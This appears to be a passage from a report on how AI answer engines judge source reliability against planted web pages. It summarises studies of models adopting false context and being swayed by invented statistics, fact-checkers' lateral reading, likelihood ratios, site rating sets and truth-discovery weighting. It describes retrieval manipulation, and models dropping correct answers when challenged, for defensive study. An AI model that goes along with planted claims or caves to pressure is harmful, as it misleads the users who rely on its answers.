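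Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 facts, mostly about creative works. When one sentence stating a false answer came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models answered before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. The models were misled less often about well-known facts. In this second test, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 85% of its answers about the most obscure subjects but 54% about the most popular.

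These figures probably overstate how easily the models are misled, because a model could reasonably treat a bare sentence before a question as a premise. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. An answer engine's instructions may therefore matter a great deal. But the engine normally reads the pages before committing to an answer, and that order is unhelpful.

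Popularity may matter less for facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that models were most resistant to new text on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for answer engines, because people often search to find out what has changed.

A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. The researchers also tested models on related facts, such as other details of a person's career. In one test, accuracy fell by 18% on questions where the related facts were best known and by 29%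 where they were least known. Asking a few related questions may therefore be a better test of a model's knowledge than repeating the same question.

Models can also resist documents too much. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only 66.7% of official-sounding documents that contradicted its knowledge. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the figure fell to 10.3%, and it often treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. It treated documents that were correct but surprising in the same way.

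A fixed rule for choosing between a model's memory and retrieved text will fail when the source it favors is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that methods that always follow the retrieved text perform very poorly when it is wrong, while one that relied on memory gained nothing when the text was right. The paper's method weighs the two. On one test with false retrieved facts, it cut the share of wrong answers given without a warning from 69% to 11% for a Qwen model. But on housing law, where the model's memory was wrong 60% of the time, the method at its planned setting did worse than a model that simply read the text.

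### Signs of credibility in newer models

Wan and colleagues found that signs of rigour hardly helped a text. Newer models can respond to them strongly, even when they are fake. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity. The researchers changed how one source presented its estimate and measured its influence:

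influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

The score measures how much a lone dissenting source influenced a model, from 0 if the model went with the other sources to 1 if it adopted the dissenter's figure. A dissenter that gave only a number had almost no influence. When it also described a plausible research method, the models moved most of the way to its estimate, and adding statistics moved them further. Statistically impossible figures had about 74% of the extra influence of valid ones.

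In one thread, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources pointed to about 82%. The analyst gave a margin of error from 48.97% to 49.03%, but with 2,400 customers in the study, it should have been about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the range as suspicious in its written reasoning but still estimated retention at 52 to 55%, an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91. When the researchers showed the models a claim like this on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six nearly always found the flaw.

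The researchers then told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that such prompts produced blanket scepticism, because trust in valid figures fell too. This fits Sonnet better than Opus. Opus's score fell by 0.24 for impossible figures but only 0.05 for valid ones, so the prompt helped it somewhat to tell them apart.

The contrast with Wan and colleagues may arise partly because a description of how someone measured a number is better evidence than an added reference, and not only because the models are newer. But someone planting a page can invent a measurement method as easily as they can invent a product.

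Some evidence also suggests that the strongest models discount sources they have reason to distrust. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) includes a preliminary test of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on messages from Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. An accusation from a trusted player made the models more suspicious of the accused, while one from a distrusted player made them less suspicious. But a model can judge players by the record they build up during the game, whereas an answer engine would have to search for an unfamiliar website's record.

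## How do fact-checkers judge where a claim comes from?

Professional fact-checkers routinely look up unfamiliar websites and spend surprisingly little time reading the sites themselves. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate websites. Historians also judge documents for a living, but most of the ten did little better than the students.

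### Three tasks on the live web

Participants thought aloud and could search wherever they liked. The first task was to compare articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500 members. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but 60% of the students chose the College's.

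The second task was to evaluate minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. The third task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California students who sued over teachers' job protections. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

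| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding and confirming who paid (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find the wage site's parent | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

One fact-checker looked at the minimum-wage article for six seconds before opening the "About" page, where she found the institute's name. She called the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful". About half a minute in, she searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened its entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. The entry described the institute as a front group and quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited its address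 and seen no sign of an institute office. She followed the citation to a radio story and searched that page to confirm the quotation. The check took a little over two minutes, and she barely read the original article.

Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs across the browser to see what others say about a site. Vertical reading means staying on the site and examining its features. Fact-checkers were faster on the first two tasks mainly because they skipped much of the text. They also knew more about individual outlets and about searching. For instance, they knew that quotation marks make a search engine look for an exact phrase.

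The fact-checkers were the slowest group on the lawsuit question because they took more care over which results to open, a habit the researchers call click restraint. One spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page before clicking on anything. She skipped the first three results, all connected with Welch's own organisation, and confirmed his name in Wikipedia and the Washington Post. A student found the correct name 16 seconds sooner on a partisan site run by a teachers' union, but he accepted it without checking and would have accepted a wrong name just as readily.

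The study included only ten fact-checkers, and two of the historians worked in much the same way as they did. The scoring also favoured lateral reading on the first two tasks, because participants earned the most points for finding out who was behind a page. Participants did not have to check whether the article's claims about Danish wages and prices were correct, which they could be even if a lobbyist made them.

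### What a site shows about itself

Participants who stayed on the College's site saw many reassuring features, including an official-looking logo, a .org address, an abstract and a doctor's name. A dishonest publisher can supply all of these as easily as an honest one. Anyone can register a .org address, as The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* points out. A site's owners also write its "About" page, so it is most useful as a source of names to search for.

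Seven of the ten historians commented on the College article's references, and several said these made them trust it more. Four of its ten references led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group. The other six were to refereed journals, but a reader would have to open the cited work to check that it supported the article's claims. Language models can be swayed just as easily, as Pradhan and Goley's invented research methods showed.

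Many college libraries teach checklists such as the CRAAP test, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew object that these lists focus on the features publishers can manipulate most easily. An answer engine that gave pages points for a named author, a recent date and a list of references would have the same weakness.

### SIFT and tracing a claim upstream

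Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, turned fact-checkers' habits into a short routine. His *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019) has four steps:

- Stop before accepting or sharing the claim.
- Investigate the source.
- Find better coverage.
- Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.

If an answer engine finds better coverage, such as a well-documented report that answers the question, it can use that and drop a doubtful page without determining whether the page's author is lying.

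To trace a claim upstream, a fact-checker follows it from page to page until reaching the earliest statement, then asks how its author could have known and whether later pages added any evidence. Wineburg and McGrew illustrate why this matters with a 2010 Washington Post report on a fourth-grade textbook, *Our Virginia*. The textbook claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, including two battalions under General Stonewall Jackson.

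A fact-checker tracing the claim back would start with the textbook's author, Joy Masoff, who told the Post that she had done her research on the internet. One of the websites she consulted belonged to the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours Confederate soldiers. The claim may not have begun there. The group dates from 1896, three decades after the war, so it could know about such battalions only from earlier records or recollections.

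The next step is to look for those records. Wineburg and McGrew found no evidence for the claim. The only Confederate document about drafting Black soldiers, General Orders No. 14, came 17 days before General Lee's surrender on 9 April 1865. Jackson had died on 10 May 1863, more than 22 months before the order, so he could not have commanded any troops it raised. The textbook gave the claim authority without adding any evidence, and anyone who counted the book and the website as two sources would have counted one claim twice.

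A claim can also change as later pages repeat it. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise on the claim that eating chocolate improves memory. Google's AI Mode led students to a news article, which led them to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate.

If the nine articles about the water filter lead back to the manufacturer's press release, the manufacturer would know whether the filter had passed but would also profit from saying it had. The certifier's register is better evidence because the certifier makes the decision that the articles only report.

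### Does teaching lateral reading work?

Fact-checkers differ from students in experience as well as method, so comparing them can't show how much lateral reading itself helps. Trials that teach it to some people and not others are better evidence. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of several ways to teach source evaluation. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

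g = (taught group's average − control group's average) / standard deviation of the scores

In the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average effect was g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75), compared with 0.42 for all the methods together. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught lateral reading would do better than about 71% of the control group. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but its confidence interval overlaps with those of the other methods, so its lead could be due to chance.

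Results also varied widely. The 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new study of lateral reading runs from −0.34 to 1.44, so some courses may have no effect or even do harm. Across all the methods, teaching improved people's search behaviour (0.51) more than their judgements of credibility (0.29). An answer engine could likewise run the right searches and then misread the results.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) compared 271 high school students who had six one-hour lessons in lateral reading with 228 who had ordinary classes. The taught students improved significantly more at judging online content. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with 136 taught college students and 94 controls, but could not say whether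 the gains would last. At Georgia State University, the scores of 3,488 students rose by 18% after 150 minutes of online lessons, according to The Conversation. This figure compares the same students before and after the lessons, so some of the gain may come from the rest of the course or from having seen the test before.

### What an engine can check, and at what cost

An answer engine can search, open pages and read them, so it could carry out most of these steps. The main drawbacks are the time and computing required. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before they reached a verdict on minimumwage.com. An engine that did the same for ten unfamiliar sites would open sixty pages for one answer. It could open fewer by checking only the sites that an important claim depends on, and by saving information about a site's owner for later questions. It can also check several sites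 at once.

Tracing a claim is harder to speed up because each page must be read to find the next. Caulfield notes that AI Mode and similar systems often link first to a page about a study, so reaching the study takes another step or two. Paywalls and blocks on crawlers can end the search early. The original document may also lack the answer. One historian spent nearly three minutes in the court filing for the California lawsuit, but the filing never mentioned Welch. An engine should therefore consider which document would contain the answer before opening the most official one.

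Checking whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it takes less work, since the engine has usually retrieved the page already. NPR reports a finding from Washington University in St. Louis that about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

Comparing dates within a story also takes little effort, and it was enough to rule out Jackson's command of any troops raised under the 1865 order. The date on a web page is weaker evidence because the publisher chooses it. Searching in another language takes at least one more query, and the claim often suggests which language to try, such as French for a story credited to a French magazine. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, a language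 few English-speaking readers would have thought to search in.

Fact-checkers do some of their work offline. Brodsky and colleagues cite research that lists contacting the speaker as one of five steps in professional fact-checking. In the minimum-wage case, some of the best evidence came from a reporter who went to the institute's office. An answer engine can use such reporting only if someone has published it.

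### Asking for the evidence again

In the NPR report, Caulfield advised people to follow up a chatbot's answer by asking it to take a "second whack", looking at the evidence and sources again and summarising them. He said this usually produces a better answer.

Caulfield bases the advice in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* on more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, which he ran while working with Google on teaching materials. Nearly any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and the most useful were requests for evidence for and against the claim. The size of the improvement is unknown because the post gives no scores and Caulfield built the automated grader himself. Part of it could come from the grader giving higher scores to longer or more balanced answers.

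In Caulfield's example, a social media post blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely repeated the post's argument. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play, and the second answer included the company's defence. It also claimed that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could earn about $60,000, compared with $50,000 from a league's 36-week season. The second answer gave a better account of the argument, but many of its citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

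The wording of the follow-up also matters. "Are you sure?" worked badly in a very small test that Caulfield reported in his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*. Digital Journal describes a test with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions in which GPT-5.2 sometimes abandoned correct answers when challenged, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept them. A challenge shows that the user has doubts but adds no new information. A request for evidence on both sides is more neutral, and an answer engine could make that request itself before replying, though this would require another round of searching. This would help least in a data void, where there may be no opposing evidence to find.

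Caulfield's proposed "SIFT for AI" puts investigating the evidence near the start and moves source-checking later. That order may suit a reader who wants to understand a debate. An engine dealing with planted pages should be more cautious about using it, because it could summarize planted claims as evidence before checking who made them.

### Giving models better evidence

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, examines how much models depend on good evidence. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims already rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating for each claim, choosing from six options ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight,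 so a model can't do well by recognising only the common ones.

Without outside evidence, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. Scores rose by 233% on average when the models received relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles. The best setup scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them.

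DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. But the summaries came from PolitiFact, whose ratings were also the answer key. The test therefore shows that models can apply a fact-checker's findings when they have them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could reach those findings from ordinary web pages. The low scores without summaries also understate how well the models did, because a model that chose "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" got no credit. Answer engines should search existing fact-checks early, though a new claim won't have one yet.

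### Signed records of origin

Image, video and audio files can carry a record of where they came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains an open standard for such records. A camera, editing program or publisher can record who issued the file and the edits made to it. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the issuer signs the record with a cryptographic key. Software can later check the signature and recompute the hash to detect whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed.

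A valid signature can show who published a file and how they say they edited it, but not whether its content is true. A camera can sign an authentic photograph of a staged scene, and a company can sign a false advertisement. A missing signature also proves little, because many honest publishers don't sign their files and a screenshot doesn't keep the original's signature. If Le Point signed all its videos, an engine could treat an unsigned one under its name as suspect, such as the fake in NPR's test. But the standard is little help in judging the ordinary web text that answer engines mostly read.

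### When the pages about a site are planted too

Lateral reading can fail if a site's owner also controls other pages about it that appear independent. One historian searched for the people behind minimumwage.com and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She tried once more, then went back to the site. An answer engine could exclude a site's own pages from such a search, but that would not have been enough here, because the same firm was also behind the Employment Policies Institute's separate website.

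Planted pages can also defend a site or company against criticism, as the paid network in China did for the penalised seller of stock-market advice. Fact-checkers often look first at Wikipedia, which has some protection because only established editors can change pages marked with a padlock, according to The Conversation. But an obscure company is less likely to have a protected page, or any page.

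More search results won't help if the same people planted them. The fact-checkers could recognise a front group partly because they already knew which outlets to believe about it, and Wineburg and McGrew stress that lateral reading depends on such knowledge. An answer engine needs some sources whose track records it has already checked, such as official registers and established news organisations. If none of them mentions a site, the engine should treat the site as unverified, however many unfamiliar pages praise it.

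## How much weight should one source get?

A source deserves weight if it is likelier to make a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(source makes the claim, if true) / P(source makes the claim, if false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, tells an engine how far to change its mind. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

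odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an answer engine starts with even odds that the water filter is certified and finds one article calling it certified. All the probabilities in this example are invented. An article like this would call the filter certified with probability 0.9 if it is and, because many writers work from press releases, 0.6 if it isn't. The article therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 1 and raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

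The certifier's register is much stronger evidence. It omits a certified filter with probability 0.02 and an uncertified one with probability 0.99, so the ratio for an omission is about 0.02. If we again start from even odds, the filter's absence from the register lowers the probability of certification to 2%. If the certifier were so slow that 30% of certified filters were missing, the ratio would be about 0.3 and the probability 23%. An engine should therefore check how quickly the certifier updates its register when deciding how much weight to give a missing entry.

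The starting probability matters too. If only one in ten filters of this kind is certified, the same article raises the probability from 10% to about 14%.

If the manufacturer would publish the same advertisement whether or not the filter had passed, the advertisement has a ratio of 1, and the engine should stay at 50% after reading it. Better writing, a cleaner layout and a list of references don't change that, because the manufacturer could add them in either case. The sentence "this is not satire" on Germain's page probably had a ratio below 1, meaning it was more likely to appear if the page's claims were false than if they were true.

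A source can also be right most of the time and still have a ratio of 1. If 90% of the headphones on sale are good, a site that recommends every pair is right 90% of the time, but its recommendations don't help anyone tell the good pairs from the bad. To estimate the ratio, an engine needs to know how often the source makes the claim when it is false. It could check a site's past articles on 50 certified filters and 50 uncertified ones. If the site described 45 of the certified filters and 30 of the uncertified ones as certified, its ratio would be the 1.5 used above.

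The ratio can differ between two statements from the same source. The manufacturer's claim that its filter passed is weak evidence, but an admission that it failed would be strong evidence, because a company would hardly ever report a failure if the filter had passed.

### What the ratio depends on

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studies the similar problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He measures the weight of an expert's opinion by the same ratio, which he calls a likelihood quotient.

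A source first needs access to the fact. In one of Goldman's examples, a person sits in a parked car with their eyes closed while someone else describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the description, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Many web pages have the same defect. A writer who has neither tested the filter nor asked the certifier can only repeat what others wrote.

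The source must also be competent on the subject in question. Goldman compares hearing a difficult mathematical statement from a mathematics professor and from a nine-year-old. But the professor's authority doesn't extend to plumbing, so an engine needs to estimate a source's competence separately for each subject.

A source with an interest in the outcome is more likely to make a false claim. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the non-profit reports were right. The company reports then criticised at most 5 of every 38 bad drugs, or about 13%, and passed at least 87%. Even if they passed every good drug, a good drug would be at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15,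 times as likely to pass as a bad one. This likelihood ratio could be higher in reality, because companies may have chosen to fund research on their more promising drugs.

Sources also differ in how much they lose if they are caught publishing something false. A certifier that lists filters that failed its tests as certified could lose the customers who pay for its judgement, while someone who posts from a new account under a false name loses only the account. This is a reason to give more weight to sources with a reputation to protect, if somebody is likely to notice their mistakes.

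A novice can't observe most of these things directly, so Goldman considers five kinds of evidence about the experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are hard for a novice to use because judging them often takes expertise the novice lacks. Goldman suggests a partial solution. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are poor evidence of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay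 well for a convincing one; GEO vendors work in such a market.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them without already knowing the right answers, because some claims become easy to check later. Only a specialist can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An engine could store sites' predictions about product launches, court rulings or election results, and score them once the outcomes were public. The scores would be most useful for judging later claims on the same subjects.

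*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that novices can't settle a dispute between experts by judging the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably work either. That doubt also applies to answer engines when a question is technical and the specialists are evenly matched. Many of the conflicts in this report are easier to settle because one side had no access to the fact or was paid.

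### Ratings by people

Several organisations already rate websites by hand. NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content and correct their errors, and treats those below 60 as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. In *News Reliability Ratings*, the company says it covers more than 35,000 sources.

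*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains (website addresses such as reuters.com). The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table gives some scores from four of the sets, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A dash marks an unpublished score.

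| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The raters mostly agree on how sites rank, but much less on how good each one is. An engine that rejected every site scoring below 0.60 would exclude Fox News using NewsGuard's scores but keep it using Ad Fontes Media's. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, compared with 29% for Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two groups rated different sites.

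The Iffy index, one of the six sets, lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site not on it the top score. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com scored 1.00 on that measure, although the fact-checkers gave it zero. Builders of answer engines make the same mistake if they treat every site that isn't on a blocklist as reliable.

Lin and colleagues filled in the missing scores statistically and combined the sets into one rating for each site. The combined rating captures 68% of the variation in the scores. Combining raters reduces the influence of any one rater's bias, but a bias they all share remains. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* later extended the approach to 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

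These scores are most useful for deciding which sites an engine should check first, and for setting starting odds when it knows nothing else. They are not likelihood ratios. A score of 0.86 for the New York Times doesn't mean that 86% of its claims are true, and nobody has measured how often each site would print a given kind of claim if it were false. A score for a whole domain also hides differences within it. Science Feedback gave the maximum score to all 892 university domains taken from a world ranking, yet a university's domain may hold medical research, press releases and students' personal pages. News.com.au had a perfect score from NewsGuard and still carried the false story about a Chinese cargo plane.

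Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep more detailed judgements. Since 2018 they have collected their debates about frequently cited sources in a public list, which sorts the sources into groups such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally not use deprecated sources. A rating can vary by subject or date. Editors consider the New York Post marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, disputed for two years after a change of owner, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began to publish error-filled articles written by AI.

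Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* tells editors to rely more on the written summary of each debate than on its coloured icon, because "context matters tremendously". For example, a deprecated newspaper can still be a good source for what it says about itself. An engine that reduced the list to one number per site would lose much of this context.

### Truth discovery

People can't rate every site on the web, so researchers have tried to estimate reliability from the claims that sites make, an approach called truth discovery. A site is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sites make it. These two estimates depend on each other, but a computer can start with a guess and improve each in turn.

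Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a common version for questions with one right answer and n possible wrong ones. Let A be a source's accuracy, meaning the probability that the answer it gives is right. The method assumes that the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so it gives any particular one with probability (1 − A)/n. The likelihood ratio for an answer that the source gives is therefore:

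A / [(1 − A)/n] = nA/(1 − A)

The loop has four steps:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Score each possible answer by multiplying together the ratios of the sources that gave it. An answer that no source gave scores 1. Divide each score by the total to get a probability.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

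For example, suppose that an encyclopaedia, a newspaper and a blog answer the same ten questions, each with ten possible wrong answers. All three agree on five questions. The blog disagrees with the other two on three questions, and the newspaper disagrees with the other two on one. On the last question all three differ. At first each source has a ratio of 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40, so each answer to the last question has a probability of 31%. The encyclopaedia was in the majority most often, so after the first round its accuracy rises to 0.92, while the newspaper's rises to 0.82 and the blog's falls to 0.64. In the second round, the encyclopaedia's answer to the last question therefore has a probability of 61%, the newspaper's 25% and the blog's 9%.

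The formula gives a source with an accuracy of 0.8 a ratio of 40 when there are ten possible wrong answers, but only 4 on a yes-or-no question. The higher ratio makes sense for honest mistakes, because two careless writers are unlikely to make the same one, but not for planted pages, whose authors choose one wrong answer and repeat it.

The loop also starts by treating the majority answer as correct. If most of the sites in the example had belonged to one company and agreed, the method would have rated them as highly accurate and the honest sites as inaccurate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent sources, and that detecting copies among billions of pages was still unsolved. Builders can reduce this risk by basing the initial accuracy estimates on answers they already trust.

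### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion web pages. Sixteen programs had extracted the facts in a standard form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers estimated both kinds of error at once.

The researchers illustrate the problem with eight pages and five programs that extract facts from them. Four of the pages gave Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two didn't mention it. Because of extraction errors, the programs reported "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each. A simple count would be tied, and would attribute the Kenya claim to some pages that never made it. The researchers' model can use the fact that three of the programs usually agree with one another to treat the "Kenya" reports from the other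 two as probable extraction errors.

When the researchers set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the test probably makes this version look more accurate than it is.

Popularity is a poor substitute for accuracy, at least on simple facts. The model scored the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. On 2,000 random sites, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank, a measure of popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. In a sample of 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9, the researchers judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

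Twelve of the 100 sites scored well mainly by stating obvious facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, could collect correct facts by repeating that each film was in Hindi. An engine should give such a score little weight when judging the site's harder claims.

The method also needs enough facts, and the programs found fewer than five on 74% of the pages where they found any. Current language models can extract far more from a page than those programs could, but the nine articles about the water filter still contain only one claim that matters, and there may be nothing on other sites to compare it with.

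### Reliability estimates in RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop to help a language model answer questions. The model answers a set of test questions using one source's documents at a time, or replies that it doesn't know. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, picks the winning answer to each question by weighted vote, and sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that matched the winners. It then votes again with the new weights.

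With N sources, a source of reliability w gets a weight of N × w − 1. If there are nine sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 7.1, and one that is right a ninth of the time has a weight of 0. For each question, the system checks sources starting with the most reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

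In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Two sources with reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.29 gave November 2018, and one with a reliability of 0.86 gave November 2017, which was right. A simple majority vote gave 2018, but weighting the votes by reliability gave 2017.

Those sources were artificial. In a harder test with nine of them, the researchers turned some into adversaries that were right only 10% of the time. Simple majority voting became much worse once there were more than four adversaries, while the weighted system held up well. That result may not carry over to planted pages, because real adversaries could answer the test questions honestly and lie only on the question they were paid to influence.

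The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by searching Google News for each of their claims:

| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Share true according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but these claims were unusually easy to check. PolitiFact had already published a verdict on every claim by the two politicians, and the searches may have found those verdicts. PolitiFact also picks statements that seem to need checking, so the figures don't mean that five-sixths of what Politician A says is false. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is harder to use on specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with. If someone hacked a reliable account, it could also suddenly start spreading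 falsehoods, and the system would go on trusting it until the next update.

### Asking a model which sites have authority

A builder could skip these calculations and ask a language model to rate each site. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested five small open models by having them score web domains from their names and comparing the scores with PageRank for 10,000 domains. The highest rank correlation was 0.75. Giving the models text from the sites as well usually made the rankings worse, although it helped when two sites were close in PageRank.

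Agreement with PageRank is a weak test of a model's ratings, since Dong and colleagues found PageRank almost unrelated to accuracy. In some disagreements the model was probably right. A regional education department in China had a PageRank of only 2 on a scale from 0 to 9 because few sites linked to it, but a model gave it 9. In others the model seems to have rated a site too highly because its name was familiar. It gave 6 to Baidu Tieba, a forum where anyone can post, which had a PageRank of 0.

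In a second test, Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. Models that answered from all ten pages were right 51 to 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When they first rated the pages and used only the three whose addresses they considered most authoritative, they were right 64 to 75% of the time. Using the three most relevant pages usually gave worse results than using all ten. The researchers deliberately mixed pages of high and low PageRank, so the gain on ordinary searches could be smaller. Still, the comparison supports adding a reliability test to an engine's reranking step.

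Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried a simpler version of such a step. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability of the source type

In one formula for weighing sources, researchers gave peer-reviewed papers a reliability of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, user-generated content 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. They chose these numbers themselves. They tested the formula with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to be misleading.

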